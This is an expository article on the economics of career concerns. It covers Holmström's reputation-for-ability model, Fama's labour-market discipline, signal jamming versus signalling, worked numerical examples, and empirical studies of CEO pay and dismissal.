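# Career Concerns, Signal Jamming and Reputation for Competence

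## Reputation for ability and how it shapes behaviour

A new employee on a fixed salary earns the same this year whatever her results. But her employer will look at those results before setting next year's salary, and so will any other firm considering hiring her, because good results suggest that she is good at the job. She therefore has a reason to do well now. Economists call such incentives career concerns. Bengt Holmström gave the theory its standard form in a 1982 article.

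Ability here means a lasting trait that raises performance and that observers cannot see directly. "The market" means whoever judges ability and rewards it later, which here is employers but in other cases is voters, investors or clients. The reward is an implicit incentive because no contract states it, and competition makes it dependable. According to a Nobel Prize (2018) background note on Holmström's work, a company that does not raise pay after good performance will lose the employee to another company.

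The market has a prior belief about her before it sees the year's results and a posterior belief afterwards. In an equilibrium of these models, each party does what is best for itself given what it expects of the others, and those expectations are correct. The market therefore knows that she wants to impress it and anticipates how hard she will try.

Career-concerns models usually assume that a manager knows no more about her own ability than the market does. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, defend this as a reasonable approximation for executives, even though we might expect people to know themselves better than strangers do. They argue that executives judge their own talent from past performance that is largely public, and that much of the uncertainty is about how well a particular executive fits a particular firm, which neither side can know in advance.

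### Updating an estimate of ability

Suppose the market's prior belief about her ability $a$ follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $m_0$ and precision $\tau$. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a confident belief has high precision. The market then observes a result $s$, which equals her ability plus random noise with mean zero and precision $\eta$. Leave effort out for the moment. The new estimate is

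$$m_1 = \frac{\tau m_0 + \eta s}{\tau + \eta},$$

an average of the old estimate and the new observation in which each counts in proportion to its precision. The reason is that Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves together, and the product peaks at the value of $a$ where the pull of the prior, $\tau(a - m_0)$, exactly balances the pull of the result, $\eta(s - a)$. Solving for $a$ gives the formula.

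With a prior mean of 0, an observation of 2 and equal precisions, the new estimate is 1. If the observation were noisier, with a quarter of the prior's precision, it would raise the estimate only to 0.4.

Precisions add, so after one result the market's belief has precision $\tau + \eta$ and is harder to move. The same good year therefore raises her reputation by less as her record grows. In the equal-precision example, a second result of 2 raises the estimate from 1 to about 1.33, and a third raises it to 1.5.

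Under this rule, the average of the estimates the market might hold after seeing the result equals its current estimate. If the average were higher, the market would already have raised its estimate. Being judged is therefore a gamble that, on average, leaves her reputation unchanged.

Real evaluators do not follow the formula exactly. Hermalin and Weisbach review the psychological evidence and conclude that people tend to put too much weight on new signals and too little on what they knew before. In the example, an evaluator might move to 1.5 after the first result when 1 is correct. Hermalin and Weisbach argue that this makes learning models matter more, because all the effects in these models come from changes in beliefs, and those changes are larger than they should be.

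### Signalling, signal jamming and commitment

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) broadly define a reputation in their setting as what others believe about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. At least three different mechanisms fit this definition, and they are easy to confuse.

In signalling, the agent knows its own type and proves it by doing something that a worse type would not find worthwhile. The standard example comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Each worker produces either 1 or 2 and knows which, but the employer does not. A unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers 0.5, and in the example it does not raise productivity. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would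 keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he gets none and earns 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets it. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct, and Spence defines equilibrium as a set of beliefs that the resulting evidence does not contradict.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also have worked, and signalling can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are the same size, each worker would earn the average product of 1.5 without signalling, which is more than either group nets with signalling.

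All of this depends on the difference in cost. If applicants could only state their productivity, their statements would be cheap talk, meaning messages that cost the sender nothing, whether true or false, and that the listener cannot check. Everyone would claim to produce 2, the employer would learn nothing, and everyone would earn 1.5. Cheap talk can still inform the listener in other settings. A driver who texts her passenger that she is waiting behind the station can expect him to believe it, since they both want to meet. How much information cheap talk conveys depends on how much the speaker gains from the listener knowing the truth. An expert who mainly wants to seem well informed falls between the applicant and the driver, and economists treat that case separately as reputational cheap talk.

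In signal jamming, an agent takes a hidden, costly action that shifts a signal from which others are learning. The agent needs no special knowledge to do this. The name comes from Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986), in which a newcomer to a market does not know how profitable it will be there and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm cuts its price to distort that evidence. The newcomer can anticipate the cut and allow for it, but the established firm still has to make it. If it charged the normal price, the newcomer would correct for a cut that never happened and overestimate its own prospects.

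The new employee is in much the same position. Suppose normal effort adds 1 to her result and the market, which cannot observe effort, expects it. She produces 3, the market subtracts 1, and the remaining 2 moves its estimate from 0 to 1 as before. Without that effort she would have produced 2, the market would still have subtracted 1, and its estimate would have risen only to 0.5. So she makes the effort, although it doesn't mislead the market, which has already allowed for it.

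A reputation for commitment can produce the same visible behaviour. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an established firm also cuts prices against a newcomer, but it does so to deter the next one. The firm operates in a series of markets, each with one potential entrant, and loses money in every price war. If everyone knows this for certain, its threat to fight isn't credible. The firm has no reason to fight in the last market, since no later entrant is watching, and therefore none in the market before it, and so on back to the first. The result changes if there is a small chance that the firm is a "tough type" that always fights, as Wolitzky (2024) supposes in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. If an ordinary firm never fought, a single price war would convince all later entrants that they were facing the tough type, so an ordinary firm would start one at once. Never fighting therefore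 can't be an equilibrium, and ordinary firms fight early entrants to pass for tough ones.

Reputation can matter even when customers have only a very small doubt about the firm's type. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) describes a firm whose customers choose the better product only if they think the chance of high effort is at least 50%. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the firm is a type that always makes high effort. Each time a customer thinks the chance of high effort is below 50% and then sees high effort, that belief at least doubles, and seven doublings would take it past 100%. By Wolitzky's version of the argument, a firm that always makes high effort can therefore meet at most six such customers, however long it stays in business.

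In Fudenberg and Tirole's price war, the newcomer is learning about its own prospects, and everyone already knows what the established firm is like. The entrants in Milgrom and Roberts's price war are learning how the established firm will behave.

The border between signalling and jamming is less firm, because it depends on what the agent knows. *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen 1997) includes both in one model, in which the established firm knows how large the market is and its rival does not. In an illustrative case, costs are 3 per period, a firm sharing a large market earns revenue of 4, a firm sharing a small one earns 2, and a firm on its own earns three times as much. In a large market, the established firm can take its full revenue at once and make a profit of 9, but this reveals the size of the market, so the rival enters and the next period's profit is 1. Alternatively,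 it can hold its revenue down to the small-market level and make 3, which keeps the rival out and lets it make 9 in the next period. Hiding the market's size earns 12 in total, compared with 10 for revealing it, so the firm hides it. The rival knows that the firm would do this, but still stays out as long as a small market is at least as likely as a large one. When small markets are rarer and being alone is valuable enough, the firm in a small market may push its revenue lower still, to a level it would never choose in a large one, to signal that it is not jamming.

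This section covers only reputation for ability. The employee is not imitating a type that always works hard, and in the basic model she has no private information about her talent to convey.

### Can the labour market discipline managers?

In a large company, the people who make the decisions mostly do not own the firm. An owner-manager who takes long lunches bears the loss himself, while a hired manager can pass it to the shareholders. The economist Eugene Fama gave an optimistic view of this problem in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980), before there was a formal model. He argued that the hired manager also bears the loss, but later, through his wage. The firm's success or failure is information about his talent, and the market revises his wage accordingly. These revisions can add up to what Fama called full "settling up".

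Fama gave three conditions that are enough for this. Talent must be uncertain and liable to change, so the market must keep inferring it from performance. The market must use the information rationally. And the wage revisions must be large enough to offset the temptation to slack. Fama admitted that the last condition, stated so generally, amounts to assuming the result, so he worked through an example. Suppose the market estimates a manager's worth by giving weight one half to the latest result, a quarter to the one before, an eighth to the one before that, and so on. A manager whose slacking costs the firm 100 this year then loses 50 in wages next year, 25 the year after and 12.50 the year after that. Over a long career, ignoring interest, these losses add up to the full 100. Talent has to keep changing for this to work, because if it stayed fixed, the market would eventually know it and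 a bad year would hardly affect the manager's pay.

A manager with three years left loses only 87.50, and Fama noted that the discipline weakens as retirement approaches. He also thought the discipline could be too strong. He suggested that young economists can easily imagine an article whose quality matters more to their own future earnings than to any publisher.

Fama's claim can be read in a weaker or a stronger way. In his account, labour markets are the main source of discipline for managers, boards and other monitors help, and takeovers are a last resort. Holmström examined the stronger claim, that market forces alone can often solve the incentive problem, and asked whether it holds when the manager's choice of effort is modelled explicitly. Following him, Hermalin and Weisbach conclude that Fama's argument is compelling but incomplete and in some ways wrong.

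Wanting to look able can change the kind of effort people make as well as the amount. It helps the party being served only to the extent that serving them well is what improves the reputation, as it is for Fama's manager, who improves his by doing what the shareholders want. A surgeon whom hospitals judge by survival rates can raise hers by taking more care or by turning away the sickest patients. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky 2024) sorts the models in much this way, into "good reputation", where the concern to look good produces more effort and better outcomes, and "bad reputation", where it produces the wrong kind of effort and worse outcomes.

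Reputation concerns can do harm even when the performance measure is undistorted. Suppose the market thinks a manager equally likely to be talented or not, and he finds a profitable project that succeeds with probability 0.8 if he is talented and 0.2 if he is not. Success would raise the market's belief in his talent from 0.5 to 0.8, and failure would lower it to 0.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so his expected reputation stays at 0.5, as the updating rule requires. If his pay follows his reputation, the project makes his pay riskier without raising it on average. If he also dislikes risk and the firm cannot see which projects he had to choose from, he will report that he found nothing worth doing. Hermalin and Weisbach add that if the market knows how risky each project is, the manager may prefer the riskiest one whatever its return, because a noisier result reveals less about him.

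## The manager who works harder to look able

Fama's manager works because slacking lowers his later pay. How hard he works depends on how much of the loss he bears and how soon. Fama chose the weights that determine this in his example, while Holmström derived them. In Holmström's model, the manager chooses her effort in private, and the market knows that she is choosing it and why.

In each period she produces

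$$y = a + e + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is her ability, $e$ her effort and $\varepsilon$ random noise with mean zero. Everyone sees the output $y$, only she sees the effort, and nobody knows the ability, including her. No contract can tie her pay to her output. Firms therefore hire her at the start of the period for a fixed wage, and competition pushes that wage up to the output they expect from her, which is the market's estimate of her ability plus the effort it expects.

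Effort $e$ costs her $e^2/2$, so its marginal cost is $e$. Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the efficient level is 1. Any further effort costs her more than it produces.

If the manager worked for only one period, she would make no effort, because she has already been paid. Firms know this and pay only for ability. The same would be true over many periods if everyone knew her ability for certain, because her results couldn't change anyone's opinion of it.

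### Two periods

Start from the end. In the second period she has no future to work for, so she makes no effort, and her wage is just the market's estimate of her ability after the first result. Suppose the market expected effort $e^*$ in the first period and subtracts it from her output before updating. In the notation used earlier, its new estimate is

$$m_1 = \frac{\tau m_0 + \eta\,(y - e^*)}{\tau + \eta}.$$

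One more unit of effort raises $y$ by one and so raises the manager's wage next period by $\eta/(\tau+\eta)$. This gain doesn't depend on the effort $e^*$ that the market expected, because $e^*$ lowers her wage by the same amount at every $y$.

Next period's money is worth a fraction $\delta$, the discount factor, of money today, so she raises her effort until its marginal cost, $e$, equals $\delta\eta/(\tau+\eta)$. If the precisions $\tau$ and $\eta$ are equal and $\delta$ is 0.9, her effort is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than half the efficient level.

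The market can do this calculation too, so it expects 0.45 and, as with the new employee, her effort misleads nobody. If she stayed idle, the market would still subtract 0.45, and her expected wage next period would fall by 0.225, a loss worth about 0.20 today. She works because idleness would save her an effort cost of only about 0.10, half of that loss.

Holmström compared her position to a rat race, which fairly describes why she can't stop but makes the two-period outcome sound worse than it is. The firm pays her 0.45 up front for the effort it expects, and after the cost of that effort she is about 0.35 better off than if her ability were known and nobody expected any effort. She would be 0.5 better off if she could promise an effort of 1 and be believed, so in this case reputation motivates too little effort.

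The argument assumes that workers and employers reason in sophisticated ways, and field data rarely show what employers knew when they set a wage. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab, in *Career concerns incentives*, therefore tested the model in a laboratory. Signal jamming did induce effort from the subjects who played workers. Mistakes took time to decline, and the subjects who played employers suffered a mild winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be one who has overestimated the worker's value. Still, their beliefs on average matched actual play very closely.

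### A whole career

With more periods ahead, a manager's effort in one year raises her wage in every later year. If her ability is fixed and the market's original guess is as precise as each result, the market's estimate at any date is the simple average of that guess and all her results so far, with expected effort subtracted from each result. An extra unit of output in year one counts for 1/2 in the next wage, 1/3 in the one after, then 1/4, and so on, never reaching zero. An extra unit in year ten counts for only 1/11 in the next wage and less after that.

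*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) gives the correct sums for these returns. With no retirement date and the same discount factor of 0.9, these sums produce the efforts below. In the right-hand column, ability changes a little from year to year.

| Year | Fixed ability | Slowly drifting ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
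| 10 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.46 |

A manager who would supply 0.45 units of effort with one future wage at stake supplies 1.56 at the start of a long career. That is too much, because her last bit of effort costs her 1.56 for each unit of output it produces, and a unit is worth only 1. She works this hard because a good first year raises every later wage, and the market gives that year a lot of weight because it knows little about her.

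The manager's incentive to work harder fades as her record grows, and if her ability is fixed, her effort eventually falls to zero. Holmström thought the idea that young people overwork fitted casual observation. He also cited personnel data in which younger workers seemed more productive than older ones in similar jobs, though he did not find the evidence overwhelming.

Fama kept incentives alive by assuming that talent changes, and Holmström modelled this as drift: next year's ability is this year's plus a random shock. Each result teaches the market something and each shock makes part of its knowledge out of date, until the two effects balance. From then on, the market always keeps a weight $\mu$ on its old estimate and puts $1-\mu$ on the newest result. If $r$ is the variance of the yearly shock divided by the variance of the noise in output,

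$$\mu = 1 + \frac{r}{2} - \sqrt{r + \frac{r^2}{4}}.$$

An extra unit of effort now raises next year's estimate by $1-\mu$, the following year's by $\mu(1-\mu)$, the one after by $\mu^2(1-\mu)$, and so on. Discounting these and adding them up gives the stationary level of effort:

$$e = \frac{\delta(1-\mu)}{1-\delta\mu}.$$

When the shocks have the same variance as the noise ($r = 1$), $\mu$ is about 0.38 and effort is about 0.85. When they have a hundredth of the noise's variance ($r = 0.01$), $\mu$ is about 0.90 and effort is about 0.46, which is where the right-hand column of the table ends up.

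A manager works harder when her talent is less stable because the return on her effort comes sooner. Whether the shocks to her talent are large or small, the yearly gains from a unit of effort add up to exactly 1 before discounting, which is Fama's full settling up. With large shocks, she receives 62% of the return next year, because the market relies heavily on recent results. With small ones, she receives less than 10% next year and the rest over decades. More accurate measurement of output also speeds up the return by raising $r$.

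If she did not discount the future, the timing would not matter, and her effort would be at the efficient level of 1 however small the drift. Fama's weights of a half, a quarter and an eighth correspond to $\mu = 0.5$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the manager in his example who costs the firm 100 loses future wages worth about 82 today. So Fama's conclusion holds exactly only if the manager's ability drifts, she does not discount the future and she is not approaching retirement. She must also be indifferent to risk, because these wage revisions expose her to all the bad luck in her results.

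Young managers also overwork when ability drifts over time, provided the market knows less about a newcomer than it will eventually know about a veteran. Their effort then falls steadily towards the stationary level. If the market began with unusually precise information about them, their effort would start below that level and rise towards it.

Although uncertainty about talent usually encourages effort, promotions can change this. In the model in *Career Concerns and Belief Precision about Talent* (Loss and Renucci, 2020), effort can increase as beliefs about talent become more precise. The paper describes a "front-runner" effect, which concerns people who will be promoted as long as they keep their current reputation.

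### What the corrigendum changes

The 1999 version of Holmström's article, the one most readers have seen, contains mistakes in its formulas. The sum for fixed ability starts one period too early, as if this year's effort could raise this year's wage, which the firm has already paid. That would change the first-year effort in the table from 1.56 to 2.56. The general formula for drifting ability has one extra factor in each term. In the stationary state, it would give efforts of 0.32 for $r=1$ and 0.42 for $r=0.01$, so drift would appear to weaken incentives.

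The stationary formula Holmström printed is correct, but it doesn't follow from the line above it. Heinsalu also repairs the proof that effort moves steadily towards its stationary level, and concludes that the results stay qualitatively the same.

Two of the corrections concern the economics as well as the algebra. The first is that effort fades to zero only if even the first bit of work is a burden. A manager who would happily work some hours for nothing will keep working those hours once her reputation is settled. The second concerns the case without discounting, where Holmström contrasted efficient effort under drifting ability with no effort under fixed ability. In that case the manager's lifetime utility is an infinite sum with no finite value, so her best choice is undefined. With fixed ability, the returns to effort, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, also add up without limit, so the formula gives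 infinite effort instead of none. The safest version of the efficiency result is that, with drifting ability, effort approaches 1 as the manager becomes more patient and her discount factor approaches 1.

### When output is not a simple sum

All of this assumes that ability and effort add together to produce output. Holmström worked through a few alternatives, and none gave an efficient outcome, even with no discounting and no noise in output.

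Suppose output rises faster and faster with ability, while effort still simply adds to output. A little extra output makes the market think the manager is slightly more able. Next year's shock then starts from that higher point, where an upward move adds more than an equal downward move takes away. If output grows exponentially with ability and the yearly shock has variance 0.2, a unit of effort that produces 1 now returns about 1.11 next year, so she overworks. Holmström thought something like this happens when more able managers get bigger jobs, because pay then rises more than proportionally with perceived ability. His limiting case is schooling, where students would work for grades even if study taught them nothing.

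Holmström also considered output that is the product of ability and effort. The efficient effort then equals the manager's ability, since a unit of effort from someone twice as able produces twice as much. He calculated that her return to effort through reputation is roughly proportional to the square of her ability. A unit of effort is worth 2 to the firm and about 4 to her if her ability is 2, but 0.5 to the firm and about 0.25 to her if her ability is 0.5. He concluded that managers whom the market rates highly work too much and those it rates poorly work too little.

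### What else the market sees

In the additive model, a more accurate measure of output always increases effort, but more information does not improve career incentives in general.

In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) derived a condition that covers much more than Holmström's case. The marginal incentive is the covariance between ability and the score, or likelihood ratio, which is the proportional change in a result's probability when effort rises slightly. The incentive is therefore stronger the more the results that effort makes likelier are those that abler people tend to get. When output is the sum of effort, ability and noise, and the last two are normally distributed, the covariance is the variance of ability divided by the total variance of output. This equals 1/2 when ability and noise have the same variance.

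A second piece of information can raise or lower the manager's effort, even when it helps the market judge her better. If the market learns how much luck there was in her industry that year, and this halves the variance of the noise, the weight on her output rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and her effort rises from 0.45 to 0.60. If the market instead sees an aptitude test that is as accurate as a year's output but that her effort can't affect, it relies less on her output. The weight then falls to 1/3 and her effort falls to 0.30.

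Dewatripont and colleagues state the general rule that, with existing information held fixed, a new observation strengthens incentives if effort moves it in the direction that suggests more talent, and weakens them if effort moves it the other way. In one of their examples, an employer can inspect the condition of a worker's machine. Good condition suggests skill, but hard use wears the machine out, so the worker spares it and works less than he would with no inspection.

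Throwing information away can therefore help. In another example, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, unknown even to her, and her grade is her talent plus her effort, which is 0 or 1. Effort costs her 0.5. If the school reports the exact grade and the market expects no effort, working helps only when her talent is 0, because the market then takes her for a 1. That gains her 1/3 on average, so she doesn't work. If the school reports only whether the grade is at least 1, a student with talent 0 needs effort to pass, and passing puts her in the same group as the 5s. When the market expects effort, a pass is worth 2, the average talent, and a student who doesn't work has a one-in-three chance of failing and getting 0. Working gains her 2/3 on average, so she works, but because everyone then passes, the market learns nothing about talent.

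The example deliberately limits talent to three separate levels. When talent and noise follow log-concave distributions (a standard class of smooth, single-peaked distributions that includes the normal), reporting the grade gives stronger incentives than pass/fail.

*Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market*, by Irlenbusch and Sliwka, reports a result that conflicts with the theory. Firms competed for workers over two periods, and all firms saw the first-period profits before making their second offers. In one version, they also saw the workers' abilities. Effort was significantly higher when ability was visible, whereas the theory predicts high first-period effort when ability is hidden and none when it is visible. One possible reason is that an employer who knows a worker's ability can work out how hard he tried, so the worker can build a reputation for hard work. Holmström's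 model excludes that motive because all its managers dislike effort equally.

### Rating colleagues

Colleagues' results also provide information about a manager, since a firm's recruits tend to have similar talents. In *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, Yildirim (2026) extends the two-period model to several people with correlated talents and asks what their employer should tell the market. To get as much total effort as possible, the employer commits in advance to a rule that turns everyone's output into a rating for each person. Ratings may be public or confidential. If they are confidential, each person's market sees only that person's rating.

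Two colleagues have talents with a correlation of 0.5, independent noise, and the same variances and discount factor as before. If the market sees both outputs, it attributes part of a good result to a strong cohort. The colleague's output works like the aptitude test, and each person's effort drops from 0.45 to 0.42. Full disclosure is therefore never the best confidential rating.

In this case, when noise and talent are equally variable, the best confidential rating is the person's own output. When the noise has four times the variance of talent, the best rating adds about a seventh of the colleague's output to her own. Her own record is then so unreliable that sharing in the group's reputation makes the market respond more to the combined figure, which her effort also affects. When the noise has only a quarter of the variance of talent, the best rating subtracts about 16% of the colleague's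 output. Yildirim calls ratings that add the colleague's output team-based and those that subtract it relative. Noise that affects both colleagues at once, such as a bad quarter for the whole office, favours relative ratings.

Making the ratings public restricts the employer, because every market can now use everyone's rating. No one's effort rises, and the employer is no better off. The workers are at least as well off, because their average wage is the same under any rating rule and they work no harder. If their effort costs are similar, the best public rating discloses everything, which in the example brings effort back down to 0.42.

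This changes when effort is much harder for some colleagues than for others. In one of Yildirim's examples, three colleagues have talents with a correlation of 0.6, and effort is one-ninth as burdensome for the third as for the other two. Publishing all three outputs yields a total effort of 4.62, while the best public rating yields 4.79. That rating has two figures. One is almost entirely the third colleague's output, and the other compares the first two, who make very little effort under this rating.

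Yildirim connects these results to stack ranking, in which managers must sort staff into fixed percentage tiers, and to pay secrecy. About 60% of private-sector workers in the United States say their employer forbids or discourages talking about pay. This fits a theory in which employers like confidentiality and workers don't, but it fits other theories equally well, such as the simple one that secrecy helps employers in wage bargaining.

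### When incentives depend on what the market expects

In the two-period derivation, the expected effort $e^*$ shifted the manager's wage but did not change her return to effort. This always holds when talent and effort are simply added together, and it is why the model has a single equilibrium. Dewatripont and colleagues point out that the result can fail when talent and effort are complements.

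Suppose a manager's output is her ability times her effort, plus noise. Mean ability is 2, and ability and noise each have a variance of 1. Her pay next period is the market's estimate of her ability. If the market expects no effort, it treats her output as pure noise and ignores it, so she has no reason to work. If it expects an effort of about 0.89, each extra unit of output raises its estimate by about 0.5. A unit of effort produces 2 units of output on average, so with a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0.9 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.89. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and the manager's characteristics don't determine which one prevails.

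An employer who pays bonuses has to consider that a worker may also work harder to look able. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies a worker who either works or shirks on a project that succeeds or fails. The employer pays a bonus for success, and the market then pays the worker according to what the outcome suggests about his ability. The employer looks for the cheapest bonuses that get the worker to work in every equilibrium.

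In their numerical example, the manager is equally likely to have high or low ability. If he shirks, he succeeds 10% of the time whatever his ability. If he works, he succeeds 80% of the time with high ability and 40% with low, but working costs him 0.5. His later pay equals the probability that the market assigns to his having high ability. If the market expects him to work, success moves that probability to 2/3 and failure moves it to 1/4. Success is then worth 5/12 more than failure in later pay, so a bonus of 7/12 for success is enough to make him work. If the market expects him to shirk, the outcome doesn't change its view of his ability, and he needs a bonus of 1. An employer who offers everyone a bonus of 7/12 may therefore get a workforce that works or one that shirks, depending on what the market expects.

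Paying everyone 1 would be safe but expensive. Gan and Li show that the employer can do better by paying identical workers different amounts, as long as the market knows the spread of bonuses but not who got which. Suppose half of them get slightly more than 1. They will work whatever anyone believes, and the market knows this, so it must treat success as at least some evidence of ability. Success is then worth at least 0.22 in reputation to every worker, so a bonus of slightly more than 0.78 is enough to make the other half work. The average bonus falls to about 0.89. Splitting the workers into ever finer groups leads to the optimum, a continuous spread of bonuses from 7/12 to 1 that averages about 0.78.

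Their general result is that the employer offers different bonuses exactly when success would improve a worker's reputation more if everyone were expected to work than at some lower level of expected effort. This never happens in Holmström's additive model, where one bonus suffices. Different bonuses also don't help if the market can see each worker's contract. The theory gives one reason why workers who look the same on paper are paid differently, and it predicts wider pay gaps where abler workers are more reliably matched to better-paid jobs. Gan and Li note that West German wages became more unequal as such matching increased, although that pattern also has more familiar explanations.

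In all these models the market's expectation about effort is correct in equilibrium. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) studies a market that is wrong about average ability and never revises that belief. The market does learn from results how productive effort is, so its error about ability leads to an error about effort. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are equally able students, but their school and future employers believe that girls have less raw talent. When Alice does better than they expect, they conclude that studying must work unusually well for her, and therefore that she must study a great deal.

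A school that values effort then tests Alice more closely, because her effort seems to respond so well to testing. Closer testing makes her results count for more, so she actually works harder than Bob. If employers reward only ability, she still earns less than he does, because they overestimate her effort and subtract too much for it when they judge her ability from her results. If they reward effort too, the pay gap may close or reverse without changing the belief about her talent.

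An overestimate of someone's ability is less stable. The results disappoint, and the market concludes that effort does little good in this case. The evaluator then pays less attention, so results count for less and effort falls, which makes the market even more pessimistic. Several equilibria can exist, and in some a small initial mistake about ability leads to a large one about effort. In both cases, Echenique and Li find that more intensive assessment reduces the error, and they suggest making assessment cheaper or rewarding teachers for getting students to put in more effort.

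## Chief executives: pay, dismissal and short-term earnings

Outsiders can't see how hard a chief executive works or how much of that effort comes from a wish to appear competent. Hermalin and Weisbach therefore consider a direct test of Holmström's model impossible and review tests of its secondary predictions. Many of these tests use data from large American companies, which disclose their results and their chief executives' pay and departures.

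### Bonuses near retirement

Holmström's manager earned a fixed wage each period, but real chief executives also receive bonuses and shares. An executive paid the full value of his output would choose the efficient effort whatever his reputation. But he would then bear all the luck in the company's results and have to pay the company in bad years, so real contracts give him much less than the full value. *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996) sets out the standard compromise between effort and risk. With the effort cost used earlier, the executive's best share of output is $1/(1+\rho\sigma^2)$, where $\rho$ measures his dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the luck. For example, his best share is half when $\rho\sigma^2$ is 1.

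Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, included reputation in the design of incentive contracts. An executive with a career ahead of him already has some reason to work, because it affects his reputation, so his contract only has to provide the rest of the incentive, and more of it as he nears retirement.

Suppose an executive has two years left, and the company wants him to gain 0.5 from each extra unit of output in both years. As before, an extra unit raises the market's estimate of his ability by 0.5, and next year's money is worth 0.9 of today's. In his last year reputation is worth nothing to him, so the bonus rate has to be 0.5. In the year before, a better reputation raises his next salary, but by only half the rise in the estimate, because next year's bonus already pays him half of what he actually produces, whatever his reputation.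 The higher salary from an extra unit is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 to him, and a bonus rate of 0.275 is enough.

Gibbons and Murphy found support for the prediction when they compared chief executives' pay with stock-market performance. Hermalin and Weisbach summarise the result as salary and bonus responding significantly more to performance at the end of a career than in the middle. The amounts were small, however. Gibbons cites a 1990 estimate that the chief executive of a typical large American firm gained at most $3 for each $1,000 of performance, though share-based pay has become more important since then.

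The delayed reward for a good year seems to be much larger than the immediate one. Hermalin and Weisbach report a study by Boschen and Smith in which a good year raised a chief executive's pay for the next four or five years, and the total increase was about ten times the first year's.

In *Incentive Pay Prior to CEO Turnover When Effort Choices Have Lasting Effects*, Barron and Chulkov (2022) compared departures that companies expected with those they did not, using data on more than 3,000 American firms and controlling for fixed differences between executives. Bonuses followed profits more closely before planned successions and among executives who had reached retirement age, but not before unplanned exits.

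Gibbons and Murphy predicted this pattern, but Barron and Chulkov explain it with a model in which nobody learns about ability. Suppose effort produces 1 this year and 0.5 next year, next year's output is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and the executive doesn't mind risk. If he is staying, a bonus rate of 1 in both years rewards him for the full effect. If he is certain to leave, he will miss next year's bonus, so the firm has to raise this year's rate to 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

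Hermalin and Weisbach suggest two more explanations. Successful executives gain power over their boards and may use it to get better terms. Boards carry out most performance-related dismissals in an executive's first few years, so they may have to promise generous rewards to those who keep their jobs. The absence of any effect before unplanned exits is only weak evidence against both explanations, because executives who leave unexpectedly may have had less power to begin with.

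An earlier study by Murphy found that pay followed performance most closely at the start of an executive's tenure, as learning models also predict. This is compatible with the finding of a stronger link at the end of tenure if the market revises its estimate of the executive's ability most at the start and the company strengthens the bonus at the end. However, a simple comparison of pay with performance cannot separate the two effects.

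### When boards dismiss

A board that loses faith in its chief executive can also replace him. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the board updates its estimate of his ability and dismisses him if it expects a new appointee to do better by more than the cost of the change. Suppose the firm's result is the sum of ability and luck, each with a variance of 1, candidates' abilities average 0, and a change costs 0.5. The board halves the result to estimate ability, so it dismisses him if the result is below −1, which happens 24% of the time. If luck had a variance of 4, the board would give the result less weight and dismiss him only if it were below −2.5, and the chance of dismissal would fall to 13%. Better information thus helps shareholders replace weak executives, but it also makes the job riskier, so candidates will want more pay to accept it.

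Geelen and Hajda (2026), in *Succession*, cite estimates that replacing a chief executive costs 1.33% to 2.18% of the firm's assets, or $133 million to $218 million for a firm with $10 billion in assets. These figures include indirect costs such as the loss of other staff.

Many studies find that poor results make a chief executive's departure more likely. The size of the effect depends on which departures count as dismissals. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so researchers usually classify departures using press reports, the timing of the announcement and the executive's age. By that method, the yearly chance of dismissal is only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the worst-performing tenth of firms than in the best-performing tenth.

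*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) avoids the classification. It assumes that departures from the best-performing tenth of firms have nothing to do with performance, and attributes any higher departure rate at other firms to worse results. The sample covers 2,727 departures from large and mid-sized American companies and some smaller ones between 1993 and 2011. About 8% of chief executives left each year in the top tenth and about 18% in the bottom tenth. By this method, poor performance caused 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related exits even at the top, gives 55%. Both figures include executives who quit or retired early because of bad results, as well as those whom the board removed.

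How much dismissals decline with tenure also depends on the method. Under the usual classification, the yearly rate of forced departures falls from 4.6% in an executive's second year to 1.0% after year 16. Researchers had taken this decline as a sign that long-serving executives become entrenched. But the classification treats most departures near retirement age as voluntary, and long-serving executives tend to be old. Jenter and Lewellen's rate of performance-induced departures falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%.

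Jenter and Lewellen reject the model with fixed ability, in which every past year counts equally and new results matter less and less. Results from three years ago have about a third of the influence of last year's, and those from four years ago have almost none. The response to new results hardly weakens in the first ten years.

The pattern is closer to Holmström's model with drifting ability, in which a result's weight is multiplied by $\mu$ each year. A fall to one third over two years implies a $\mu$ of about 0.58, close to the 0.5 in Fama's made-up example. A value of 0.58 would mean that the yearly shocks to ability have nearly a third of the variance of luck, and that at a discount factor of 0.9 the manager's effort would settle at about 0.79 of the efficient level. On this reading, reputation would keep motivating executives long after their appointment.

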